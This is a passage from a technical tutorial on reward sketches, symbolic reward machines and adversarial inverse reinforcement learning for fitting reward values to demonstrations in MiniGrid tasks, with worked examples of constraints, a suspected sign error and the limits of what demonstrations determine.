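      | reach_goal  => ?1 :: reward_fn(done,   traj[1:])
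      | _           =>  0 :: reward_fn(after,  traj[1:])
```

This program works forwards from the first step. It no longer has to search for an earlier `unlock_door`, because being in the state `after` already means the agent has unlocked the door.

Door closings are harder to represent in an ordinary reward machine. If the limit were fixed at five, the machine could use six copies of the state `after`, one for each number of closings from zero to five. But the limit depends on ?2 and ?3, so the designer doesn't know how many copies to draw until after fitting.

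Symbolic reward machines can handle cases like this. Zhou and Li define one as a tuple ⟨Q, Ψ, R, δ, q₀, Acc⟩:

| Symbol | Meaning | In DoorKey |
|---|---|---|
| Q | the machine's internal states | before unlocking, after unlocking, done |
| Ψ | true-or-false tests on the whole trajectory so far | "the agent has just closed the door, and the penalties are still below the limit" |
| R | functions that compute a reward from the trajectory so far | ?3 |
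| δ | rules (q, ψ, r, q′) | in state q, if test ψ is true, pay r and move to q′ |
| q₀ | the initial state | before unlocking |
| Acc | the accepting states | done |

At each step, if a rule starts from the machine's current state and its test is true, the machine outputs that rule's reward and moves to the new state. Otherwise it stays where it is and outputs a constant, normally 0. A machine is deterministic if at most one rule can apply at a time. The designer has to ensure this, because two overlapping tests would leave the reward undefined.

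An ordinary reward machine tests only for events at the current step and gives constant rewards. A symbolic reward machine can use counters and holes in both its tests and its rewards. The DoorKey machine therefore needs only one state for everything after the agent unlocks the door, with a counter for how many times the agent closes it.

Holes are the variables that remain free once the machine is given a trajectory. If a test contains holes but doesn't refer to the trajectory, such as ?6 + ?7 ≤ 0, its truth depends only on how the holes are filled. Zhou and Li use such tests as symbolic constraints.

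The agent still observes only the environment, not the machine's state, so its reward can depend on things it has to remember. This is sometimes unavoidable; Zhou and Li cite a 2021 proof by David Abel and colleagues that, for some kinds of task, no reward based only on the current state and action can express what the designer wants.

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) later used the same name for a different kind of machine, whose tests are logical formulas about the environment's current state, so nobody has to write a separate function to label events. The machine's rewards are ordinary numbers, and there are no holes to fill.

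The choice between a free-form program and a machine is largely a matter of convenience. A machine suits a task with clear stages, where the same event means different things at different stages. In KeyCorridor, for example, dropping the key is a mistake before the agent unlocks the door but necessary afterwards, because the agent needs its hands free for the target. A free-form program is probably easier when the rewards depend mostly on counts and past events. For example, the ObstructedMaze machine is the most complicated of the three machines but has only three states, and nearly all of its logic is in its tests and counters.

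### Constraining the values

Suppose a designer fills the DoorKey sketch with these values:

| Hole | Event | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ?1 | reach the goal | 1 |
| ?2 | unlock the door | 0.5 |
| ?3 | close the door | −0.1 |
| ?4 | pick up the key | 0.2 |
| ?5 | drop the key before using it | −0.1 |

These values look reasonable because the goal earns the most, the intermediate steps earn less, and mistakes are penalized. An agent that picks up the key, unlocks the door and reaches the goal receives 0.2 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.7.

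But these values allow the pick-and-drop loop from the first section. Each round earns 0.1, so fifty rounds, which take 100 steps, earn 5. After 18 rounds, the loop has earned more than finishing the task would. If the agent picks up and drops the key fifty times and then finishes the task, it earns 6.7 in total, so the best plan is to put off the task until time has almost run out.

Discounting doesn't solve this. Zhou and Li trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.99, so each reward counts 1% less for every step the agent waits for it. Fifty rounds are still worth about 3.2, while finishing is worth less than 1.7.

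The constraint ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0 removes the loop. If the designer changes ?5 to −0.2, each round adds up to 0 before discounting, and the reward for finishing stays at 1.7. With discounting, each round still gives a tiny net reward, because the penalty comes one step after the reward. But an agent that picked up and dropped the key forever would collect only about 0.1 in total, less than the 0.2 it gets for picking up the key and keeping it.

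The designer can apply the same reasoning to other tasks by looking for sequences of actions that return the agent to where it started and making sure that none of them yields a positive total reward. KeyCorridor has two such loops, both involving the key. Before the agent unlocks the door, it could repeatedly pick up and drop the key to collect the pick-up reward. Afterwards, the program rewards dropping the key, so the agent could keep picking it up to drop it again. Zhou and Li constrain both pairs of rewards.

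A constraint that gave the pair of actions no net reward wouldn't work for the balls in ObstructedMaze. The agent has to pick up a ball and put it down elsewhere, and the sketch rewards both actions to encourage this. The program instead limits exploration rewards, so the agent can earn them only a few times by repeatedly picking up a ball and putting it down.

A designer can also prevent a reward loop by changing the program's structure. The DoorKey program could give the reward ?4 only the first time the agent picks up the key. The loop would then be harmless for any values of ?4 and ?5, as long as dropping the key isn't rewarded. This is safer than a constraint in one respect, because Zhou and Li's fitting method discourages constraint violations but doesn't rule them out. However, an agent that drops the key by accident would then get no reward for picking it up again.

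The full list of DoorKey constraints, with Zhou and Li's captions, is:

| Caption | Constraint | Do the example values satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward reaching the goal | no hole is larger than ?1 | Yes |
| Penalize dropping unused key | ?5 + ?4 ≤ 0 | No, the sum is 0.1 |
| Reward unlocking door | ?3, ?4 and ?5 are no larger than ?2 | Yes |
| Penalty for closing door | ?3 ≤ 0 | Yes |
| Mildly penalize door toggling | ?3 + ?2 ≤ 0 | No, the sum is 0.4 |

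The framework also allows constraints with "or" and "not", but the experiments use only lists like this one, in which every line is a simple linear inequality and all must hold.

These constraints exclude less than the captions suggest. If every hole is 0, all five lines hold and the agent never receives any reward. The constraints also allow the filling from the first section that subtracts 5 points for picking up the key. The KeyCorridor list rules out such a penalty by requiring the reward for finding the key to be at least 0, and a DoorKey designer could add the same line for ?4. The constraints don't fix the overall size of the rewards either, since multiplying all five values by ten doesn't change which lines of the table hold or the outcome of the condition in line 7 of the sketch. Any further narrowing would have to come from the demonstrations.

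Constraints are not always necessary. Zhou and Li still trained a good DoorKey agent without any, although it took longer.

### A constraint that probably has the wrong sign

The last line of the table doesn't fit the sketch. Its caption is "Mildly penalize door toggling", and Zhou and Li explain in the 2021 appendix that it limits the penalty for closing the door. But the printed constraint, ?3 + ?2 ≤ 0, requires the penalty for closing the door once to be at least as large as the reward for unlocking it.

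It also has a strange effect when the program runs. Line 7 of the sketch cancels the penalty if ?3 × (number of closings) + ?2 is below 0. At the first closing, this expression is simply ?3 + ?2. So whenever ?3 + ?2 is below 0, as the constraint nearly always requires, the program cancels the penalty at the very first closing and at every later one:

| ?2 | ?3 | ?3 + ?2 | Meets the printed constraint? | Closings that cost anything |
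|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | No | The first five |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | No | The first |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Yes | The first |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 | Yes | None |

The only exception is when the two values cancel exactly, as in the third row, which a fitting algorithm that works with real numbers will almost never produce. In the 2022 version, the penalty applies only while the sum is strictly above 0, so this exception disappears and the agent never incurs the heavy penalty that the constraint requires.

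The sign is probably reversed, and the constraint should be ?3 + ?2 ≥ 0. The penalty for closing the door once could then be no larger than the reward for unlocking it, which matches the caption and the explanation. The example values would also satisfy this constraint.

KeyCorridor offers further evidence, because its sketch has the same kind of limit. The corresponding constraint, captioned "Moderately reward opening door", is ?5 − ?8 ≤ ?2. It ensures that the first door doesn't exceed the limit, except when the two sides are equal. The matching constraint for DoorKey would be ?3 + ?2 ≥ 0, which ensures that the first closing doesn't exceed the limit.

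Zhou and Li may instead have meant to stop the agent from collecting reward by repeatedly opening and closing the door, since the printed constraint has the same form as the one for the key, ?5 + ?4 ≤ 0. But the agent can unlock the door only once, so there is no such loop to prevent. If the program did give ?2 for every opening, the constraint would make the loop more rewarding, because line 7 would cancel the closing penalty and leave the agent with the full 0.5 each time it opened and closed the door.

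Both papers print the constraint with the same sign, so it isn't a typesetting accident in one of them, though the later paper could plausibly have copied a mistake from the earlier one. The 2021 paper also says that training minimises the expected reward, where it must mean maximises, and the 2022 paper corrects this. The training results don't show which sign the code used, because an agent can learn to solve DoorKey whether or not closing the door is penalised.

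Running the program is a better way to catch this kind of mistake than reading the table, where a caption and an inequality can each look fine without matching the program. It is quick and doesn't require training an agent. For each caption, the designer writes a short artificial trajectory, such as one in which the agent unlocks the door and closes it six times. The designer then draws random values for the holes that satisfy the constraints and looks at the rewards. With the printed constraint, almost every draw gives zero reward for all six closings.

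## Fitting the numbers to demonstrations

Suppose an expert walks to the same destination ten times. The dry route takes 6 steps. The wet route takes 4, one of them across a wet tile. The designer writes a reward with one hole:

reward = −(number of steps) − ?w × (number of wet tiles)

The dry route scores −6 and the wet route −4 − ?w. The expert goes dry nine times and wet once. What is ?w?

If the expert always took the higher-scoring route, using both would mean the scores were equal and ?w was exactly 2. That leaves the nine-to-one preference unexplained. IRL methods therefore often assume a softer rule, under which the expert picks a route with probability proportional to exp(total reward). Then

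P(dry) / P(wet) = exp(−6) / exp(−4 − ?w) = exp(?w − 2).

Setting this ratio to 9 gives ?w − 2 = ln 9, so ?w is about 4.2. Two of those points offset the two steps that the wet route saves, and the other 2.2 account for how strongly the expert prefers the dry route. (If the expert had never gone wet, no finite value would fit best, a problem for the next section.)

The estimate of ?w depends on the assumed rule. An expert who stayed dry 99 times in 100 would give ?w = 2 + ln 99, or about 6.6, whether they hated puddles more or chose more consistently. The estimate is also rough, since ten walks give a standard error of about 1. A thousand walks in the same proportions would reduce that to about 0.1.

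A computer can find the same answer by trial and error. With ?w = 3, the rule predicts that the expert goes wet 27% of the time. In the demonstrations the expert does so only 10% of the time, so ?w has to rise. At 4.2 the prediction matches the demonstrations and the search stops. For any hole that multiplies a count, the best fit likewise makes the predicted average count equal the average count in the demonstrations.

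### From two routes to every trajectory

In general, a completed program l gives a trajectory τ the probability

p(τ | l) = p(τ) · exp(l(τ)) / Z_l, where Z_l = Σ p(τ) · exp(l(τ)).

As before, l(τ) is the program's total reward for the trajectory, and p(τ) is its probability under the environment's passive dynamics. In the calculations below, p(τ) covers only the environment's part, meaning the chance of the starting layout and of each outcome that follows an action. Both routes in the wet-tile example have the same p(τ), so it cancels. The sum Z_l runs over every possible trajectory and makes the probabilities add up to 1. (The main text of Zhou and Li's 2021 paper prints Z_l with an extra factor of p(τ). Their appendix uses the form given here.)

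Fitting then means choosing the values for the holes that make the demonstrations as probable as possible. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the standard IRL problem this way, with later rewards discounted. Fitting takes one line of algebra when there are two routes, but a real sketch presents three difficulties.

The sum has far too many terms to compute directly. MiniGrid has seven actions, so even 20 steps allow about 80 quadrillion action sequences. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives both this problem and the need to know the environment's dynamics as reasons to avoid the direct calculation in large environments.

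The program's total reward can also jump as a hole's value changes, as it does with the limit on door penalties, so following the slope of the fit can send the search in the wrong direction.

The program takes whole trajectories as input, whereas neural IRL methods usually train on shuffled batches of single state-action pairs. The DoorKey program needs the whole trajectory because its score for a sixth door closing depends on the first five.

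### The contest behind GAIL

Zhou and Li avoid the long sum with an approach from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Older IRL methods train an agent on each reward they try and compare the agent with the expert, which is slow. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) showed that when the reward is unrestricted, this procedure amounts to making the agent visit the same states and take the same actions as often as the expert does. They proposed matching these frequencies directly.

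GAIL does so by training two neural networks against each other. A discriminator D(s, a) looks at one state and action and estimates the probability that they came from the expert. The agent trains to produce behaviour that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. In Zhou and Li's notation, the discriminator maximises

J_adv = E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_agent[log(1 − D(s, a))],

where each E is an average over that party's steps, and the agent tries to make J_adv small. (The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) writes the same contest with the labels reversed, so that a high D marks the agent.)

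GAIL produces an agent but no reusable reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, got a reward out of the contest by fixing the discriminator's form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)).

Here π(a|s) is the agent's probability of taking the action, which is available to the algorithm, and f is a neural network learned by training the discriminator. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes the same formula as a sigmoid of f − log π, so the discriminator gives "expert" a probability above one half wherever f exceeds log π. Once the agent behaves exactly like the expert, the optimal discriminator outputs one half everywhere. This requires f = log π, so f equals the log of the expert's action probabilities. Researchers still build on this design. For example, *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) adds supervised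 guidance from the expert's data.

The resulting f is an odd kind of reward because, in the wet-tile example, it penalizes choosing the wet route rather than stepping onto the wet tile. At the fork, f is ln 0.9 ≈ −0.1 for the dry route and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3 for the wet one. After the fork there is only one way to go, so f is ln 1 = 0 at every step, including the step onto the wet tile. *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) identifies this f as the advantage function, which measures how good an action is compared with what the expert could expect in that state, counting everything that follows.

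### The 2021 algorithm

Zhou and Li jointly train an agent, a neural reward f and a sampler over hole values. A sketch cannot simply replace f, because of the jumps and the need for whole trajectories.

The sampler, written q, is a Gaussian distribution with a mean and a variance for each hole, so DoorKey's five holes require ten numbers. A small neural network outputs these numbers, but its input is always the same string of twenty ones, so it is just a complicated way to store them. Filling each hole with its mean gives what Zhou and Li call the most likely program.

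Each round of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. The agent makes m attempts at the task.
2. The most likely program scores those attempts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, such as PPO, uses the scores to improve the agent.
3. The sampler draws K sets of hole values (16 in the experiments), and each of the resulting programs scores the same attempts.
4. The neural reward adjusts to tell demonstrations from generated trajectories more accurately.
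5. The sampler adjusts towards programs that make the neural reward get it wrong.

The agent trains only on rewards from the readable program, whereas in GAIL it trains on the discriminator's output. This prevents the agent from directly exploiting quirks of the neural network.

The discriminator also differs from the one by Fu and colleagues. It compares the neural reward with the program's reward, using exp(program reward) where theirs has the agent's action probability. For step t of a trajectory,

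D_t = exp(f_t) / (exp(f_t) + exp(l_t)).

The score of a candidate program l is then

J(l) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σ_t log D_t(τᵢ) + average over E of Σ_t log(1 − D_t(τ)),

with weights

wᵢ = [exp(l(τᵢ)) / π_A(τᵢ)] / Σⱼ [exp(l(τⱼ)) / π_A(τⱼ)].

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| l_t | the program's reward for step t, given the trajectory it belongs to |
| f_t | the neural reward for step t |
| D_t | the estimated probability that step t came from the expert |
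| τᵢ | the agent's i-th attempt, with i and j running from 1 to m |
| π_A(τᵢ) | the product of the agent's probabilities for all the actions in that attempt |
| wᵢ | the attempt's share of the total weight |
| E | the set of demonstrations |

The first half of J(l) is high when generated trajectories are misclassified as the expert's, and the second half when the expert's are misclassified as generated. The neural reward is trained to classify both correctly, so it maximises the same expression with D_t and 1 − D_t swapped, averaged over the sampler's draws.

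Zhou and Li write these products out separately, and the published version of one has f where it should have exp(f). With that misprint, the two probabilities for a step would not add up to 1, so the form above uses exp(f).

The sampler maximises

E_q[J(l)] + H(q) + J_c(q).

E_q is an average over the programs the sampler might draw. H(q) is the entropy of q. It rewards a wider spread, which keeps the Gaussian from shrinking to a point too early. J_c(q) penalises violations of the symbolic constraint.

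#### Reusing the agent's attempts

To score a program, the algorithm needs trajectories that the program would make likely, but it only has trajectories from the agent. The weights correct for this difference. This technique is called importance sampling.

Suppose the agent takes the dry and wet routes 50 times each, and the candidate is ?w = 4.2. The totals are −6 for the dry route and −8.2 for the wet one, so each dry attempt gets nine times the weight of each wet attempt. The dry attempts therefore carry 90% of the weight, which is the share this program predicts. The unknown Z_l would appear in both the top and the bottom of every weight, so it cancels, and so does p(τ).

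When attempts are long, their weights can become very uneven, and a handful of attempts can then determine the result. For example, if two 50-step attempts have the same total reward, but the agent chose its actions with a typical probability of 0.8 in the first and 0.7 in the second, the second gets about 800 times the weight of the first.

Training the agent on the most likely program helps keep the weights even. In a deterministic environment without discounting, an agent that had fully learned that program, while also being rewarded for keeping its choices varied, would produce each trajectory about as often as the formula predicts, so the weights would be nearly equal. The match is worst early in training, when the agent rarely does what the expert does. One remedy, described by Fu and colleagues, is to combine the agent's policy with a rough estimate of the expert's when calculating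 the weights.

Zhou and Li prove in the appendix that a closely related estimate, which uses two separate batches of attempts, becomes more reliable as m grows. But the guarantee depends on the square of the smallest probability the agent gives to any possible trajectory. If the agent gives each action a probability of at least 1%, that smallest probability could be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for a 50-step trajectory, and no feasible number of attempts would make the guarantee useful.

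#### Moving the sampler without a derivative

The algorithm improves the sampler by drawing programs, scoring them and shifting the Gaussian towards those that scored well. It never needs the slope of the program itself. In symbols, the estimate is

∇E_q[J(l)] ≈ (1/K) Σₖ J(lₖ) · ∇ log q(lₖ),

where ∇ is the slope with respect to the sampler's parameters. For one hole with mean μ and variance σ², the slope of log q with respect to the mean is (h − μ)/σ², with h the drawn value.

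Go back to the ten walks, and use the average log-probability of a walk as the score. The sampler currently has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and it happens to draw these two values:

| Drawn ?w | Score | (h − μ)/σ² | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −0.524 | −2 | 1.048 |
| 3.5 | −0.351 | 2 | −0.703 |

The average of the two products is about 0.17. It is positive, so the mean moves up, towards 4.2. The exact slope at 3 is also about 0.17, and the algorithm estimated it just by running the formula twice.

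This method can handle jumps in the score. Some draws of the door-closing penalty fall on one side of a jump and some on the other, so the average score changes smoothly as the Gaussian moves. But the method is noisy, because real draws rarely balance as neatly as these two. With twelve holes, 16 draws give only a rough idea of which hole made a program good.

#### Handling the constraints

In principle, J_c gives an infinite penalty if the sampler has any chance of drawing a forbidden program. A Gaussian sampler always does, so Zhou and Li check only its mean.

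Reward Sketches rewrites each inequality in the form u ≤ 0. For the rule against repeatedly picking up and dropping the key, u is ?4 + ?5. The penalty is 100 million times log(1 + exp(max(0, u))). While the constraint holds, the penalty is constant and doesn't affect the search. At u = 0.1 it is about 5 million higher, which should overwhelm the rest of the objective.

The agent therefore trains on a program that satisfies the constraints, or nearly does. However, some of the 16 draws may violate them. If the mean is on the boundary of one constraint, half of all draws violate it, and the algorithm scores those draws like any others.

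#### Putting rewards on the scale of probabilities

The discriminator treats exp(l_t) as if it were the probability of an action. But the sketch assigns a reward of 0 to an ordinary move and 1 to reaching the goal, which makes exp(l_t) 1 and about 2.7. To lower these values, the sampler outputs one extra value, log ẑ, which the algorithm subtracts from every reward during fitting. The agent still trains on the original rewards.

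No single constant is right for every situation. When all seven actions have a reward of 0, the right value is ln 7, or about 1.9, but when one has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, it is about 2.2. Subtracting the constant also penalizes every step, so long trajectories get less weight during fitting, although the reward the agent receives includes no such penalty.

The full method should find roughly the same value as the simple calculation. If a program generates trajectories just like the demonstrations, the best neural reward equals the program's reward at every step, and D_t is one half throughout. The direct push on a hole that multiplies a count is then half the difference between the average count in the demonstrations and the average count in the generated trajectories. The wet-tile search stopped exactly where that difference is zero.

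However, every generated step adds a negative logarithm to J(l), so the objective also favours programs that generate short trajectories. In the wet-tile example, the wet route is shorter, so this would push ?w somewhat below 4.2.

### What the 2022 version changes

In the 2022 paper, Zhou and Li split the task into two simpler ones. The neural reward learns to recognise the expert, much as in Fu and colleagues' method, and the program then learns to imitate the neural reward.

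| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The discriminator compares the neural reward with | the program's reward | the agent's action probability |
| A program scores well if | it makes the discriminator fail | its rewards are close to the neural reward |
| Weights on the agent's attempts | Yes | No |
| The agent trains on | the most likely program | the most likely program |

Zhou and Li arrive at this by treating the neural reward as a noisy reading of the program's reward. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, the mismatch between the two becomes a squared error:

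J_soft(q, f) = E_q E_τ [½ Σ_t (l_t − f_t)²].

E_τ averages over both the agent's attempts and the demonstrations. Zhou and Li describe adding the same noise to every step of a trajectory, but the squared error strictly requires separate noise at each step. The neural reward maximises J_adv − J_soft, so it has to distinguish the demonstrations from the agent's attempts while staying close to a reward the program can express. The sampler minimises J_soft plus the constraint penalty, minus 0.01 times its entropy.

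These signs differ from those in the paper's printed algorithm, which adds the squared error in both updates. As printed, the updates would increase the difference between the program and the neural reward. Zhou and Li's conference slides support the corrected signs, since they describe the second step as optimising the sampler "to match" the neural reward.

Training also adds random noise to f before passing it to the discriminator. Zhou and Li show that the noise does not change the ideal solution, because its positive and negative values cancel out.

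The change removes the uneven trajectory weights, which were probably the most fragile part of the 2021 method. If a hole is just the reward for an event, fitting it is now almost trivial, because the best value is the average neural reward over the steps where the event happens, adjusted by a constant that again puts the two rewards on the same scale.

But this also changes what the number means. Suppose the neural reward has converged to the log of the probability that the expert takes each action. An expert who is at the locked door with the key unlocks it 95% of the time, so the neural reward for unlocking it is −0.05. On ordinary steps, the expert's choice typically has a probability of 60%, which gives −0.51. After the adjustment, ordinary steps get 0 and unlocking the door gets about 0.46, as does picking up the key if the expert does that equally reliably. These values measure how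 predictably the expert acts when the opportunity arises, not how much the action matters for the task.

The wet tile gives a worse result. Once the agent imitates the expert perfectly, the neural reward for stepping onto the tile is 0, about the same as for any other step after the fork. The squared error is therefore smallest when ?w is close to 0, although the correct value is 4.2.

The algorithm would not keep ?w at 0. An agent trained on ?w = 0 would take the wet route 88% of the time, the discriminator would detect this, and the neural reward would start to give lower rewards to steps on that route. The neural reward also moves towards the program, which reduces the conflict. But ?w wouldn't stay at 4.2 either, because the squared error pulls it down as soon as the agent behaves correctly. Where ?w ends up depends on the relative strength of these effects.

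Fu and colleagues were aware that f mixes the reward for a step with the value of what comes later. Their method can split it into two parts,

f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The network h absorbs the value of being in a state, which leaves g as the reward proper. According to *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, if the true reward depends only on the state and g has the same restriction, g recovers it up to a constant. Zhou and Li use the unsplit f. Fitting the program to g would probably work better for cases like the wet tile, though the guarantee would not cover sketches that count past events.

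The method still trains good agents in MiniGrid, as a later section shows. Many different values can make a useful reward there, and the constraints already narrow the choice. But a designer shouldn't read the fitted numbers as the expert's own valuations.

### Running the expensive part once

Both algorithms score 16 programs on every attempt in every round. That is slow, because each program has to search the past.

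Most of that work doesn't involve the holes. Zhou and Li therefore run the unfinished sketch once on each trajectory and leave the holes in the output as unknowns. An attempt at DoorKey might produce this:

| Step | Event | Output of the unfinished sketch |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | picks up the key | ?4 |
| 25 | unlocks the door | ?2 |
| 27 | closes the door | 0 if ?3 + ?2 < 0, otherwise ?3 |
| 31 | closes the door again | 0 if 2 × ?3 + ?2 < 0, otherwise ?3 |
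| 48 | reaches the goal | ?1 |
| all others | | 0 |

Once the counting is done, scoring 16 programs only requires inserting 16 sets of numbers into a short list of expressions, with no further searching. This saves the most work for ObstructedMaze, whose program does the most searching. The demonstrations never change, so the algorithm could process them once and reuse the result throughout training.

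This trick only works for parts of the program that can run without the hole values. If a hole determined which events the program counts, the program couldn't count them until that hole had a value.

### What the algorithm returns, and how sure it is

The 2021 algorithm returns the most likely program and the trained agent. The 2022 version returns the agent and the sampler, whose mean gives the program. The program is the part a designer can reuse, by training a new agent on it from scratch, possibly in a larger environment. The returned agent learned from rewards that kept changing as training updated the sampler.

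The sampler also has a variance for each hole, but as implemented, this variance is a poor guide to how much the demonstrations reveal about the hole's value. It can look like a margin of error because, in the mathematics behind both methods, q approximates a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of plausible hole values given the data.

One reason is that the objectives average over demonstrations, whereas a Bayesian calculation would add up the evidence from each. A thousand walks should determine ?w about ten times as precisely as ten walks do, but the printed objectives give the same variance for both if the different kinds of walk occur in the same proportions.

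The 2022 version also multiplies the entropy by 0.01. When the fit around the best value is roughly bell-shaped, this makes the standard deviation a tenth of what it would be with the full entropy term. The designer could make the algorithm look more or less certain just by changing this multiplier.

The sampler also treats the holes as independent. Suppose the data constrain the sum of two holes tightly but each value only loosely, so that their plausible values have a correlation of −0.99. A Gaussian with a separate variance for each hole can't represent that correlation. Its best fit shrinks both standard deviations to about 14% of their true size, which makes two poorly known numbers look well known.

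The target of the fit is also uncertain, because the sampler compares programs against an estimated neural reward that could differ with another random start. The variance within a single run doesn't include this uncertainty.

A wide distribution for a hole is more informative than a narrow one. If neither the agent nor the expert ever triggers an event, its reward has no effect on the fit, and the entropy term keeps widening the distribution for that hole. A designer who sees a wide distribution like this should distrust its mean, which then reflects the starting value and the constraints. But a narrow distribution doesn't show that the expert's behaviour determined the reward. An untrained agent drops the key often enough for the reward for dropping it to affect the fit, even if the expert never does.

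## Checking what the demonstrations can determine

Suppose the expert in the wet-tile example takes the dry route all ten times. The probability of this is [1 / (1 + exp(2 − ?w))]¹⁰, which keeps rising with ?w, so no finite value fits best. It is 35% at ?w = 4.2, 83% at 6 and 99.7% at 10. The demonstrations set no upper limit on ?w, but they do rule out low values, because an expert with ?w below about 3 would take the dry route ten times in a row less than 5% of the time.

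Flawless demonstrations have the same effect on a whole sketch. If a DoorKey expert never drops the key, that is evidence that ?5, the reward for dropping it, is not high, but not evidence of how low it is. The constraints also limit ?5 only from above (it may not exceed ?1, ?2 or −?4), so they allow a penalty of 200 as readily as one of 0.2. Similarly, if the expert always reaches the goal, the fit to the demonstrations keeps improving as the reward for finishing grows. The fitting algorithm still returns finite numbers, but their size presumably depends heavily on the starting values, the entropy term and the length of training.

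This may be why extra demonstrations made little difference in some of the 2021 experiments. When Zhou and Li cut the number of demonstrations from ten to one in DoorKey and KeyCorridor, training took about as long. If all ten demonstrations contain the same events equally often, the other nine add little information about the holes. In ObstructedMaze, six demonstrations worked about as well as ten, but with fewer than six the results got drastically worse.

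If an event cannot happen in the expert's environment, the demonstrations put no upper or lower limit on its weight, as with lava in the inverse reward design example.

### Values that trade off against each other

Here are three ways to fill the DoorKey sketch, all with a penalty of −0.1 for closing the door:

| | Filling A | Filling B | Filling C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ?1, reach the goal | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
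| ?2, unlock the door | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| ?4, pick up the key | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| ?5, drop the key | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Total for solving the task | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Total for solving it after dropping the key once | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Total if time runs out with the key in hand | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total if time runs out after unlocking | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

All three meet the constraints, once the sign of the door-closing constraint is corrected. They also give every successful run the same total, as long as the agent doesn't close the door too often. The agent must be holding the key to unlock the door, so by then it has picked the key up exactly once more than it has dropped it. The total is therefore

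?1 + ?2 + ?4 + (number of drops) × (?4 + ?5).

These four holes affect the total reward of a successful run only through two sums. Dividing the 1.7 points differently among the key, the door and the goal doesn't change that total, but this division is much of what the designer hoped to learn from the expert.

The difference matters for training because filling B penalizes the agent 0.3 for picking up the key. A fully trained agent would still pick it up, because it recovers the lost reward at the door, but an untrained one might learn to leave the key alone.

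The tie isn't quite exact, because the likelihood compares the demonstrations with everything the expert could have done, including running out of time, and the fillings score those failures differently. An expert who always finishes with time to spare provides little evidence about how to score them. The limit on door penalties also depends on ?2 and is five under A, ten under B and three under C. To separate A from C this way, someone would have to close the door at least four times in one run.

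The pattern behind the table is potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Without discounting (γ = 1), the additions along a path cancel except for the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. Filling B is filling A plus a potential of −0.5 while the agent carries the key and the door is still locked. Picking up the key then loses 0.5, and dropping it or using it gains 0.5. Filling C adds a potential of −0.2 between unlocking the door and reaching the goal.

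According to Skalse and Abate (2024) in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, only one other kind of change to the reward leaves behaviour exactly the same for two standard models of a noisily optimal expert. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. The rewards in these sketches depend only on the state and action, so they cannot be changed in this way.

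### What a fixed structure removes

Without a structure, the ambiguity is enormous. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, write down every reward that explains a given policy π when rewards may change over time:

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a|s) + ν_t(s) − γ E[ν_{t+1}(s′)].

Here ν can be any function of the state and the time step that is 0 at the end, so it has one free number for every state at every step. Shehab and colleagues narrow the choice by looking for the reward that changes least often over time, or the one that needs the fewest features.

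A sketch narrows it much further. The DoorKey program gives a reward of 0 for every ordinary move, so it can't express a potential that depends on where the agent stands. The only potentials left are ones that change when one of the five events happens, such as the two in the table.

In principle, discounting removes even these ambiguities, because exact shaping would then need a small reward at every step and the sketch has none, but in practice it barely helps. Suppose the expert picks up the key at step 12 and unlocks the door at step 25, with γ = 0.99. Moving c points from the door to the key changes the discounted total by only 0.11c, so an error of 0.1 in the total becomes an error of about 0.9 in c.

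The 2022 KeyCorridor machine is designed to subtract the rewards for opening doors from the reward for the key, so the door reward cancels out of that stage's total whenever the expert finds the key. The 2022 algorithm still assigns the hole a value, but that value depends on which of many equally good rewards its neural network has learned.

### How fast the error falls

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) work out what demonstrations can determine when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Such rewards include those from sketches whose holes only multiply event counts.

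The paper's main tool is the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. In a deterministic environment, under the expert model used so far, the curvature is the covariance of the event counts across the trajectories the model predicts from a given starting position. The wet-tile example has only one count, which is 1 on 10% of walks and 0 on the rest, so the curvature is its variance, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

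Two settings of the weights lead to the same behaviour exactly when the curvature along the line between them is zero. In the deterministic case, this means that switching from one setting to the other adds the same amount to the reward of every possible trajectory from the same start. The directions of zero curvature don't depend on the weights, so a designer can look for them before recording any demonstrations, by counting events in a varied set of artificial trajectories and checking which combinations of the counts are the same for all trajectories with the same start.

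Where the curvature isn't zero, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. For d weights, a deterministic environment and an expert who fits the model, the large-sample formula is roughly

curvature × (error)² ≈ d / n.

Ten walks with a curvature of 0.09 give a squared error of about 1.1, which agrees with the standard error of about 1 in the previous section. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in such environments.

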